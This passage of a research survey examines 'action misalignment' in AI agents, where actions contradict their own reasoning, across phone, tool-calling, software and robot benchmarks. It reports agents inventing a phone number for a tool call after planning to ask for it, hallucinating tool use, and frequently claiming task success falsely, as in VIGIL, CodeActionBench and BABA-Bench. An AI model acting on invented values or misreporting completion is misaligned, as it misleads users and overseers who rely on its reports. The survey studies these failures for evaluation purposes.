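These five agents are also not untrained in the usual sense, since all had extensive training on other screens. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025) examined a general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sorted by hand the errors in 67 AndroidControl cases that the model got right without extended reasoning and wrong with it. In only 8.9% of them, about six cases, did correct reasoning end in an inconsistent response. The sample is small and unusual, since it leaves out every case the model also failed without reasoning, but it gives no sign that this failure dominates in a general model.

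The same analysis found that 47.8% of the supposed errors were actions that could have continued or completed the task but differed from the reference. Such harmless differences can also inflate Dong and colleagues' execution gap.

Dong and colleagues also tested UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report that both gaps shrank as the models grew, but the execution gap was still above 10% at 72 billion. This conflicts with their results table, where the two 7-billion-parameter versions have execution gaps of about 9.2% on the same benchmark. If both figures are right, the gap did not shrink between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

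Results for the two GUI-Owl models were also mixed. The larger model had a smaller execution gap on CAGUI and AndroidControl but a wider one on AITZ. Larger models usually chose better actions, but there is only weak evidence that they follow their own correct reasoning more reliably.

### Comparing the action with the reasoning directly

Dong and colleagues compare the reasoning and the action with the reference, but not with each other. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the action matches the reasoning, which is close to judgment C from the first section.

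The researchers used three larger models as judges: GUI-Owl-32B, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and UI-Venus-Navi-72B. Each judge generated an action from the agent's reasoning 32 times, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer. They then compared the agent's actual action with the consensus of the three judges. Using several judges and many attempts makes the result less dependent on any one model or attempt.

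The results for 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B were:

| | Action matched the reasoning | Action did not match the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 5,531 | 456 |
| Wrong action | 1,976 | 2,037 |
| Share of actions that were right | 73.7% | 18.3% |

The agent was far more likely to fail when its action did not match its reasoning. These failures are on single steps, so they do not show how often a mismatch made a whole task fail. Part of the difference comes from the method. The judges are strong phone agents, so their consensus will often be the right action, and an agent that departs from it will often be wrong.

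About half of the wrong actions matched the reasoning, so the agent was carrying out a bad plan. The 2,037 wrong actions that did not match the reasoning (20% of all steps) include any action misalignment the judges detected. They also include cases where the agent planned one wrong action and took another, because Qu and colleagues did not separately check whether the plan was right.

The judges' errors make even the overall mismatch rate uncertain. On a test set of 648 cases that the researchers had chosen and labelled by hand, the judges wrongly flagged 51 of the 324 consistent cases (15.7%) and caught 309 of the 324 inconsistent ones (95.4%). If they performed equally well on ordinary steps, and p is the true share of mismatches, then the 24.9% they flagged would satisfy

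0.954p + 0.157(1 − p) = 0.249

This gives p ≈ 0.12, less than half the measured rate. The correction is rough because hand-picked cases may be easier or harder than ordinary ones, but it shows that a modest rate of false alarms can substantially inflate the measured rate when most steps are consistent.

Other results suggest that the agents usually follow their reasoning. Qu and colleagues held one reasoning trace fixed and generated the action many times. On all but a few steps, the agent chose nearly the same action each time. An agent could still choose the same wrong action every time, but random variation between the reasoning and the action does not seem to be a large part of the problem.

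Writing out its reasoning can make an agent's actions less accurate. In one version of AndroidControl, the agent receives an instruction for the individual step as well as the overall goal, so it has little left to plan. GUI-Owl-7B took the right action on 86.3% of these steps without reasoning and on 77.0% with it. Some of this drop may occur when the agent reasons its way to a different plan, so the drop does not show that correct plans led to wrong actions.

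### The wrong kind of action, or the wrong place

Qu and colleagues sorted 108 of the inconsistent cases by what had gone wrong:

| Type of mismatch | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action type | 66 | 61.1% |
| Wrong target | 40 | 37.0% |
| Invalid action | 2 | 1.9% |

In the first group, the reasoning calls for one type of interaction but the agent outputs another, such as tapping when it had planned to type. Qu and colleagues label these planning or action-selection errors. If the plan was right, however, they are the clearest examples of action misalignment, because imprecise aim cannot explain why the agent tapped instead of typing. They are also relatively easy to detect from the text, and *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses a check of this kind to reward agreement between reasoning and action during training.

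The 61% figure comes from one agent and a small sample, so the true share for that agent could plausibly be from about 52% to 70%. Other methods give very different proportions. In the baseline agent that Cai and colleagues used to test their training method, 1,279 of 1,339 mismatches on AndroidControl involved the action type or swipe direction, and only 19 involved coordinates. Their program could compare coordinates only if the reasoning included them, so it would have missed many badly aimed taps. It also relied on keywords, so it could count a mention of an app's "Home" tab as a plan to press the phone's Home button.

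### Whether a missed tap is action misalignment

Agents that work from images can also fail at grounding, the step of turning a described target into coordinates. Every tap needs coordinates, and taps make up 54% of the reference actions in AndroidControl and 72% in CAGUI. AgentCPM-GUI-8B writes these coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction.

An agent that also receives a list of screen elements and their positions can copy the coordinates from the list. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all of the errors they examined on ScreenSpot, a test of pointing at targets in screenshots, were wrong coordinates. Such errors almost disappeared on AndroidControl, where they supplied the positions as text with the screenshot. The two tests differ in other ways, but this suggests that the form of the input matters a great deal.

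In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) distinguish grounding errors from bad planning. In a grounding error, the agent intends the correct visible target and chooses a compatible type of action, but its coordinates or low-level action miss. A judge model assigns this label only if the agent's reasoning indicates the correct target. The judge found grounding errors in 27.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and in 70% of its failures on WebForge, a set of web tasks. These rates are not comparable with an execution gap, because most of the labels apply to whole tasks of up to 50 steps and one task can receive several labels.

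Such errors arguably count as action misalignment, because the plan was right and the action was wrong. Better planning would not have helped. If an agent means to archive an email but taps the adjacent delete button, the user loses the email just as if the agent had issued the wrong command. The model also generates the tap coordinates after the plan, as it would a command name, so both errors occur at the same point in its output.

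The argument against counting the wrong tap as action misalignment is that the agent would probably have missed the button even if someone else had written the plan. ScreenSpot tests this by having a person specify the task, so the model only has to locate the right element. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash located it in at most 53% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in at most 27.5%. These models generally had trouble pointing, which would affect their actions whether or not they had written a plan.

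The images in the model's context also affect the error rate. When Choi and colleagues added full screenshots from earlier tasks to GPT-5.4-mini's context, grounding errors on OSWorld rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. They fell to 22.5% with small crops of the relevant areas and more selective retrieval. These results are consistent with cluttered images making targets harder to locate, although the changes also affected other kinds of failure.

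The second argument is more convincing for a tap that falls just outside the intended button (C = 1). A tap that lands on a neighbouring button is still hard to classify. *MobileWeave* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for phone agents, avoids the issue by labelling missed targets and misread content as a single visual category. This rule is simple to apply, but it would hide any case in which the agent saw both buttons clearly and chose the wrong one.

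Counting missed targets separately would make the execution gap more informative, because reducing them requires better pointing rather than closer agreement between plan and action. Missed targets may also be a shrinking part of the problem. Cai and colleagues' baseline agent, built on a 9-billion-parameter model from 2026, hit the target in 91.8% of cases on the phone section of a revised ScreenSpot.

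### Steps that should end the task

None of these studies reports an execution gap for "task complete" or any other terminating action. Dong and colleagues give gaps only for all actions combined, though they report that stopping was the reference action in 11% of steps on AITZ, 13% on CAGUI and 17% on AndroidControl.

Their largest gap still limits how much missed stops can explain. GUI-Owl-7B had an execution gap of 21.8% on CAGUI, where only 13.3% of steps called for a stop. Even if the agent had correctly planned every one of those stops and then failed to make it, at least 39% of the gap would have come from other steps. The data do not show whether the agent wrongly stopped on some of those other steps. Most of the other gaps are smaller than the share of stops, so missed stops could explain all, some or none of each.

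The other studies do not fill this gap. Qu and colleagues report 66 cases with the wrong action type, which could include an agent that planned to stop and scrolled instead, but they do not list the types involved. Cai and colleagues exclude terminating actions when they select mismatched steps for training, and they do not list these actions separately in their count of mismatches.

Choi and colleagues classify stopping too early as a cognitive failure, alongside misunderstanding the goal. In one of their examples, an agent has to stream a video in the media player VLC. It opens the right dialog, misses the Play button and ends the task because it believes the video is playing. The missed click is a grounding error, but the agent's final action, ending the task, follows a wrong plan.

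## Tool-calling agents: naming the right step and calling the wrong tool

An agent that calls tools by name doesn't have to click on a particular spot on a screen, so imprecise aim can't explain a mismatch between its plan and its action. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user supplies a user ID and asks an agent to set up two-factor authentication. The tool also requires a phone number, which the user has not given. The agent concludes in its reasoning that it should ask for the number, but then calls the tool with +1234567890, which appears nowhere in the conversation.

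This is action misalignment in the narrow sense (T = 1, A = 0, C = 0). In tests built around missing values, the open model Qwen3-8B made the tool call anyway in 17.4% of the cases where it had decided to ask or take another step first. After further training, it did so in 4.5%. Software agents depart from their stated thoughts less often, in roughly 1% to 4% of ordinary steps.

### The same request with a value removed

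Lu and colleagues tested agents on 300 pairs of situations that differ in one condition. In the first situation, the user's message contains every value the tool needs, so the agent should make the call. In the second, the message leaves out one value, so the agent should ask for it. An agent that always asked questions would fail the first situation in each pair. The researchers sampled four responses to each situation.

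A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, read only the agent's reasoning and recorded whether the agent noticed the missing value and what it decided to do. The judge did not see the function call, so it could not infer the plan from the action. A separate check recorded whether the agent called a function, and which one.

The table compares the original Qwen3-8B with three versions trained for tool use. ToolRL used reinforcement learning, LoopTool refined its training data over repeated rounds, and StateAlign is the researchers' own version. The first column of figures is a share of all responses with a missing value, the next two are shares of the responses in which the model noticed it, and the last is a share of those in which the model also decided to ask or take another step first.

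| Version | Noticed the missing value | Asked for it correctly | Planned to call anyway | Decided to wait, then called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 68.8% | 9.9% | 17.4% |
| ToolRL | 94.6% | 70.4% | 10.5% | 16.4% |
| LoopTool | 95.4% | 80.6% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| StateAlign | 95.2% | 83.2% | 6.4% | 4.5% |

All four versions nearly always identified the missing value, but they differed in what they did next. Of every 1,000 responses in which the original model identified it, about 99 contained a plan to make the call anyway. Roughly 150 contained a plan to wait, followed by the call. Most of the model's wrong calls therefore contradicted its plan. A few of the plans to wait may also have been wrong, because they include plans to take some other step first when only the user could supply the value.

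LoopTool planned to call a tool about as often as the original model, but it was only a third as likely to call one after deciding to wait. Its training seems to have brought actions closer to plans without improving the plans. StateAlign did better on both measures, but the difference from LoopTool in the last column is about 12 calls out of roughly 1,000 responses per model, too small to establish that StateAlign is better. LoopTool may also have had an advantage, because Lu and colleagues built their training examples partly from LoopTool's data and may have drawn test cases from the same source.

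These results somewhat support the view that untrained agents are more prone to the failure, but training on tool use alone was not enough. ToolRL was almost as likely as the original model to call a tool after deciding to wait. The amount of practice in asking questions doesn't explain this, since requests for missing information made up 2.9% of ToolRL's training data and only 1.3% of LoopTool's.

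The wrong actions here were ordinary tool calls, so the failure is not limited to terminating actions. The test focuses on situations where mistakes are likely, so 17.4% does not estimate how often the model contradicts its plans in general.

### Training on paired situations

To train StateAlign, Lu and colleagues took recorded tool-use conversations and edited one condition at a time. This produced about 30,000 examples of five kinds, in which the agent should make a call, ask the user, look something up, decline because no tool can do the job, or stop because the request is complete. They linked 55% of the examples to a counterpart that required a different action.

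The training has two parts. The first rewards the outcome of a short interaction. When a task requires a call and the agent completes it, the reward is

R = 0.8^(k − 1) · α · c

Here k is the step on which the agent makes the required call. The factor α is 1, or 0.5 if the agent also makes unnecessary calls. The factor c is 1 if the agent then continues or stops correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that asks for the phone number and makes the required call on its second step receives 0.8, or 0.4 if it also makes an unnecessary call. If it makes the required call before it has the number, the attempt ends with a reward of 0.

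The second part scores individual tokens in the reasoning and the action. A fixed copy of the original model calculates how probable each token is in the current situation and in the paired one, with a description of the right course of action for each. The score is

r = log p(token | current situation) − log p(token | paired situation)

The researchers limit r to between −1 and 1. Suppose the user has not given an image's ID, and the agent has written "the user didn't". If the next word, "mention", has a probability of 0.6 here but would have a probability of 0.3 if the user had given the ID, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

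In the phone-number example, a decision to ask would tend to get a positive score and the tool call a negative one, so this part of the training could correct the call without discouraging the plan. It does not compare the plan with the action, but the two should agree more often because both have to suit the same situation.

We don't know how much the token scores contributed to the fall from 17.4% to 4.5%, because Lu and colleagues do not report that rate for a model trained on outcomes alone. They do report that when the agent had to look up information, the original model did so in 75.2% of cases, the version trained on outcomes alone in 81.9%, and the full version in 88.2%. Those cases came from the training pool, so they do not show how well the improvement carries over to new tasks.

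StateAlign was also less likely to stop partway through a request. Lu and colleagues tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use over several turns. On turns that needed more than one call, StateAlign failed after making too few calls 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.2% for LoopTool and 9.9% for a version trained on the same edited situations with a simple right-or-wrong reward for each step.

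Making too few calls isn't necessarily action misalignment, because the agent may have planned to stop. In one case, a tool for starting a car returned an error because the doors were unlocked. The original model reported the problem and asked whether to lock them, while StateAlign locked them and tried again. The original model probably did what it had planned, but the plan was too cautious.

The tendency to call tools remained strong after training. In another test, which offered the agent no tools, the original model hallucinated tool use in 59.8% of cases and StateAlign in 56.1%.

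### Judging that a task needs a tool, and then calling it

A model can also judge correctly that a task needs a tool and then not use it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured judgment and behaviour separately. They first gave a model a task and a list of tools and asked it to mark each tool as essential or not, without running anything. They then gave it the same task with working tools and recorded which ones it called. Of the benchmark's 1,076 tasks, 310 need tools throughout, 368 need them only for some parts, and 398 don't need them at all.

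The judgment and the action can each be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. The directional gap compares the two in which they differ:

directional gap = P(right judgment, wrong action) − P(wrong judgment, right action)

The two kinds of mismatch can cancel out, as with the execution and reasoning gaps on phones. On the mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of zero because each kind occurred in 4.89% of cases.

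The most striking difference was between two versions of Qwen3-235B, an "instruct" version that answers directly and a "thinking" version that reasons at length first. The four outcomes are percentages of tasks, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Version and type of task | Both right | Right judgment, wrong action | Wrong judgment, right action | Both wrong | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
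| Instruct, tools needed | 53.23 | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.61 | +42.58 |
| Thinking, tools needed | 92.16 | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.18 | +1.96 |
| Instruct, no tools needed | 6.28 | 1.76 | 38.94 | 53.02 | −37.18 |
| Thinking, no tools needed | 4.77 | 19.85 | 13.57 | 61.81 | +6.28 |

On tasks that needed tools, the gap fell from +42.58 to +1.96. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model turn a correct judgment into a call. But the results on the other tasks suggest the thinking version may simply have been more likely to call tools. It acted correctly on 95% of tasks that needed tools, up from 55%, but on only 18% of tasks that needed none, down from 45%.

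The instruct version's judgments also may not reflect much knowledge. They were right on 97% of tasks that needed tools but only 8% of tasks that didn't, so the model marked tools as essential for almost every task. A model that usually answers "yes" would show a large positive gap whenever it failed to make a call.

Results for other models do not suggest that reasoning is a general remedy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a gap of +44.51 on tasks that needed tools. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, turning on extended thinking reduced the gap on those tasks from +10.00 to +3.87, but raised it from +8.55 to +33.67 on tasks that needed no tools. GPT-5 judged 82% of the mixed tasks correctly but acted correctly on only 9%.

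Reasoning therefore seems to help more when a model is likely to omit a necessary call than when it is likely to make an unnecessary one. The missing-value test is consistent with this, because the original Qwen3-8B reasoned before acting and still made calls that should have come later, according to its own reasoning.

Many of the "wrong" actions in this benchmark were only wasteful. Qwen3-Max correctly avoided tools on only 18% of the tasks that needed none, but it solved 96% of those tasks. More importantly, the judgments came from a separate prompt, so they don't show what the model planned when it acted. The directional gap measures a form of the knowing-doing gap, but we can't convert it into a rate of action misalignment.

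### The wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong arguments

An agent with a correct plan can still choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong arguments. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 tasks that require an agent to combine several tools, such as a web search and a calculator. The agent, an open model called FireFunction-V1, wrote each step as a thought, the name of a tool and the tool's input. People marked each part as correct or incorrect and rewrote any incorrect parts before the agent continued.

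The researchers sorted the corrected steps into five cases:

| Case | Thought | Tool | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 5 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |

Case 5 comes closest to naming the right step and calling the wrong tool. If the agent plans a calculation in its thought but then runs a web search, the action clearly departs from the plan.

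Case 1 is harder to classify. Suppose an agent writes that it needs the weather in Lyon on 3 June, and then requests the weather for 6 March. The date contradicts the plan, so C = 0. If the agent had written only that it needed "the weather in Lyon", the plan would have been incomplete, and the call could still have followed it. The five cases do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

Nath and colleagues mainly asked 16 models to choose between the original faulty step and the human correction, and counted the steps on which each model failed to prefer the correction. The models often failed when only the arguments differed, which suggests that wrong arguments are hard to spot. These results do not establish how often agents in general make each error, or whether they produce wrong arguments more often than wrong tool choices.

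### Software agents, labelled by hand

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, measured how often agents' actions depart from their reasoning in ordinary work. They studied three bug-fixing agents (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands) and sampled 40 runs from each, about 10 of them successful. Across all 120 runs and 2,822 steps, they labelled by hand whether each action followed from the thought just before it.

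| Agent | Mismatched steps, all runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 3.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

These labels correspond only to judgment C. Some of the mismatched steps may have followed a wrong thought or been harmless, so the rate of action misalignment could be lower than the rate of mismatched steps.

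Even a single mismatch can delay an agent by many steps. In one run, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and set out to refine it. It chose a suitable kind of action but submitted an empty fix. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the mismatch prolonged the run to step 38.

All three agents had more mismatches in failed runs, but this doesn't show that the mismatches caused the failures. Harder bugs could produce both. Longer runs also have more chances for a mismatch. RepairAgent had at least one mismatch in 12 of its 30 failed runs and 1 of its 10 successful runs, but the failed runs averaged 40 steps and the successful ones 22. Even at the successful runs' rate of 0.8% per step, about 27% of 40-step runs would contain at least one mismatch. That rate is based on little data, since 0.8% of about 220 steps is only one or two steps.

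These agents are old by 2026 standards. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, and the AutoCodeRover runs came from its first version. The average success rate across the three agents was about 27%. Bouzenia and Pradel suggest that newer reasoning models might make fewer such errors, but they did not test this. The hand labels are still a useful check on the much higher rates that automated methods sometimes report.

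### How reliable the model judges are

Labelling thousands of steps by hand is slow, so researchers often use another model as the judge. For the missing-value test, Lu and colleagues compared their judge's labels with the majority label from three separate Claude Opus annotations. The two agreed on 90.0% of 80 decisions, which were chosen to include more of the rare kinds. After adjusting for how common each kind was, the researchers estimated agreement at 97.5%. They report no human labels for this check, so it would not reveal mistakes that both models share.

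A judge error rate of 2.5% could change StateAlign's result a lot but would have little effect on the original model's. In about 42 of every 1,000 responses where StateAlign noticed the missing value, it appeared to decide to wait and then make the call anyway. If the judge had mistaken 20 plans to call for plans to wait, nearly half of those 42 cases would be wrong plans that the agent carried out. The same 20 errors would remove only about an eighth of the original model's roughly 150 cases.

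Judging whether a tool call is right can be harder. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested six judge models on calls from five models, including GPT-5.4, which was also one of the judges. They used 3,808 task records with easy, medium and hard versions of the user's request. Each judge gave a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the structure of the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. The researchers compared these marks with those of a program that had the correct calls. If the judge gave 1 and the program gave 0.5, for example, they counted this as 50% agreement.

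Without the correct calls for reference, the judges' agreement with the program fell to about 77–82% on the hard requests for most of the models that produced the calls, and was 69–73% for the weakest. Larger judges did little better than smaller ones. These figures may overstate how well the judges detect errors, because their prompt made full marks the default. A judge that gave full marks to every call would agree with the program wherever the call was correct.

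Giving the judges the correct calls as a reference improved agreement for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but reduced it by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues attribute the reductions to judges penalising valid calls made in a different order from the reference. With the reference, the judges agreed with one another on 79.1% of marks, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only about 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

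Letting the judge reason first made almost no difference, changing agreement by at most 0.3 percentage points for QwQ-32B. A form with separate criteria for each mark raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points in one test with the reference calls. In a second test with different models, the benefit was smaller and disappeared on hard requests.

One person checked 120 of the hard records and agreed with 92.7% of the marks from the program that supplied the reference marks, but with only 82.5% of its marks for argument structure. The program checks the names of the arguments but not their values, so a call with an invented phone number would get full marks for its arguments as long as the phone-number field was present. The benchmark therefore does not show how well judges catch the error in the two-factor example.

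AgentJudgeBench also does not test whether judges can tell that an action contradicts its plan. That may be easier, since the judge can compare two pieces of text without working out the correct answer. But false alarms would be a problem, as they were with phone agents, because mismatches are rare. If 3% of steps contained a mismatch, close to the rate for OpenHands, and a judge correctly labelled 95% of matching steps and 95% of mismatched ones, nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

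## Ending a task: agents that finish and do not stop, or stop before they finish

Agents often carry on after finishing a task or stop before finishing it. In simulated houses, the vision-language model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported this in 201 of them. In simulated healthcare cases, about a third of agents' clear claims to have finished were false. However, most of these studies compare the agent's behaviour with the state of the task and do not examine its plan. The few that examine the agent's reasoning do not show that action misalignment occurs mainly in actions that end a task.

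### Missed and premature stops

*Diagnosing with Insights*, which presents a program for finding errors in records of agents' runs, defines both failures formally. A missed termination occurs when the agent has given its final answer but keeps reasoning or calling tools:

missed termination = there is a final output, and the agent continues after it

A premature termination occurs when the agent's last output does not meet the task's requirements for ending:

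premature termination = not goalMet(last output, end requirements)

Here goalMet is a yes-or-no judgment by a language model. The end requirements, such as an exact answer with a stated level of confidence, come from the task's instructions.

Neither definition mentions the plan. The program checks for action mismatch separately, by comparing each action with the purpose stated in the step before it. An action can meet two definitions. For example, if an agent writes that it will run the tests next and then submits its code, it has stopped too early and contradicted its plan.

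The definition of missed termination requires a final answer. An agent that turns on a lamp as instructed, then wanders around the house until it runs out of steps without giving a final answer, does not meet the definition, although it clearly failed to stop. Here, the broader term "missed stop" means any failure to stop once the task is complete.

Either failure can follow a right plan or a wrong one:

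| Task complete? | Plan | Action | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | **Stop** | **Continues** | **Missed stop through action misalignment** |
| Yes | Continue | Continues | Missed stop through a wrong plan |
| **No** | **Continue** | **Stops** | **Premature stop through action misalignment** |
| No | Stop | Stops | Premature stop through a wrong plan |

A record of the agent's behaviour is enough to identify a missed or premature stop, but determining whether the plan was right requires the reasoning trace.

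### Reaching the goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIGIL, a benchmark that measures both failures. It consists of 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. At each step, the agent sees one camera image from its own position. It can move, look up or down, interact with a point in the image, or make a report. It receives no message about whether an action worked.

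The agent can end an episode only through the report, and the limit is 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task. In the simplest tasks, the agent has to click on a named object, walk up to one, find one that is out of view, or report whether one is open or closed, or on or off. Harder tasks combine several steps, such as finding a container, opening it and taking something out.

Each episode receives two scores:

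W = 1 if the goal condition holds when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise

B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent ends the episode with a correct report, and 0 otherwise

An agent that turns on the lamp and reports success scores 1 on both W and B. If it turns on the lamp but never reports, W is 1 and B is 0. If it reports success while the lamp is off, both scores are 0 and this counts as a false report. The average of W − B over all episodes is the share in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly. This average may miss some failures to stop, because an agent that walks up to an object and then wanders off could score 0 on W.

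The table shows seven of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in most detail. All figures are percentages. The last two columns show how often a model made no report after reaching the goal and how often it made a report without reaching it.

| Model | W | B | Goal reached, no report | Goal not reached, report made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 0.7 | 57.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 4.2 | 61.1 |
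| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 50.4 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (instruct) | 39.2 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (thinking) | 30.7 | 26.4 | 6.8 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 1.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 91.7 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao's B was more than twice as high. InternVL made no report in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal. After that point, it mostly moved around the house. When any of the ten models reported correctly, it did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first reaching the goal.

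Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem, falsely reporting success 650 times. It made a report in 91.7% of the episodes where it had not reached the goal and 94.0% of those where it had, so whether it reported barely depended on whether it had reached the goal.

Across the ten models, 65–88% of false success reports came at zero progress, meaning that no part of the goal condition had improved since the start. For example, the agent was no closer to the target and had not changed the relevant object. An agent at zero progress may still have acted, for instance by clicking on the wrong object.

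### Whether the agents knew they had finished

VIGIL scores an agent's behaviour, not its reasoning trace, so it alone cannot distinguish an agent that knew it had finished but did not stop from one that did not know. It also cannot determine why an agent makes a false report. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent may have misjudged the situation or may use the report as a default way to end the task.

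Some results suggest that the agents did not recognise that they had reached the goal. InternVL reached the goal without reporting it correctly in 225 episodes, and 128 of these came from two of the simplest tasks, clicking on a named object and walking up to one. In the clicking task, the click only marks the object and changes nothing in the scene, so the next image gives no sign that it landed correctly. In the walking task, the agent has to come within 1.5 metres of the target, which is hard to judge from a single image. An agent that clicks again or takes another step may be unsure whether it has finished.

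Models also misread what they saw. When the task was to report an object's state, GPT-5.4 met the goal condition in 92.8% of episodes but gave the correct report in only 72.0%. In one example, Doubao looks at a closed microwave, writes that the door is open and reports "open", so its report follows its mistaken reasoning.

Occasional slips between plan and action are also unlikely to explain InternVL's missing reports, because the agent usually had more than one chance to report. It clicked on the right object in 99 episodes but received credit for only 20. If it had three steps left each time and failed to report in the other 79 episodes (80%), its chance of not reporting at each step would have to be about 93% (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). This suggests a persistent cause, such as not recognising success or a strong tendency to keep acting.

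Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents were wasting so many steps on failed actions that they had too few left to finish and report. After each action, the researchers told the agent whether it was too far away to interact with the object and whether something had blocked its path, but not whether it had reached the goal. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Change in false reports | Change in episodes with no report |
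|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |

Gemini and Doubao reached more goals and reported nearly all of the additional ones. InternVL hit obstacles about 7 times per episode, down from about 12, but left just as many episodes unreported, so wasted movement does not explain most of its missing reports. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports but more often ran out of steps instead, and its B hardly improved.

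A more informative test would tell the agent when it had reached the goal. If InternVL then stopped, it had probably failed to detect that it had arrived in the earlier runs. If it output that the task was complete but kept walking, that would be much better evidence of action misalignment.

The wording of the instructions does not seem to be the cause either. The standard prompt warned agents not to report success just because the scene looked right, which might have made them too cautious. When Chen and colleagues removed the warning for 20 open-model configurations, B changed by at most 4.8 points. InternVL made no report in 68.2% of all episodes without the warning, compared with 66.1% with it.

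Extended reasoning had a mixed effect. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B failed to report reaching the goal far less often than the instruct version, and its B was higher. But it also reported more often when it had not reached the goal, with 260 false success reports compared with the instruct version's 153. Part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to report at all, much as the thinking version of Qwen3-235B called tools more often whether or not a task needed them.

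### Newer models and agents that work from text

More recent models rarely keep going after they succeed, at least in one set of robot tasks. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking objects or passing one from hand to hand. The model controls the robot by calling functions or writing short programs. It ends an attempt by calling "done" and reporting whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the physical result.

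Each configuration made 75 attempts. Claude Opus 5 ran in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and one that the researchers used for most models.

| | GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | Claude Opus 5 (shared harness) | Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Succeeded, made no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Succeeded, claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
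| Failed, claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Only 4 of the 126 successful attempts ended without a claim, and all four reached a limit on tool calls or time. The agent may have been about to stop in some of them. False claims of success were more common, especially for Opus 5. Its claims of success were correct about 73% of the time in either harness, compared with 95% for GPT-6 Astra.

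The comparison with InternVL is not controlled. Lyu and colleagues' agents received information about contact and the robot's position and could look through several cameras, so they had better evidence of whether they had finished. Still, none of the models was fine-tuned for these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra ended 68 of 75 attempts with a correct claim. An agent that works from images can therefore usually stop correctly even without training for its task.

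A missing claim does not always indicate a problem with stopping. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those ended when it ran out of its allowance. Continuing to work was reasonable in attempts where it had not finished the task.

Premature stops are also common in agents that work only from text. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care. In one, the agent has to find out which insurer will pay for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, for 1,974 runs of up to 150 actions each.

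The agents missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 runs. In 744 of these (71%), the agent called "finish" before completing the required work, while only 219 reached the action limit. Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had performed any operation, such as placing an order.

Human reviewers also read the summaries that agents wrote when they finished. Of these, 717 clearly claimed that the case was complete, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. The share that were true ranged from 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 88% for Claude Opus 5. The reviewers' initial agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.48), and others settled the disagreements.

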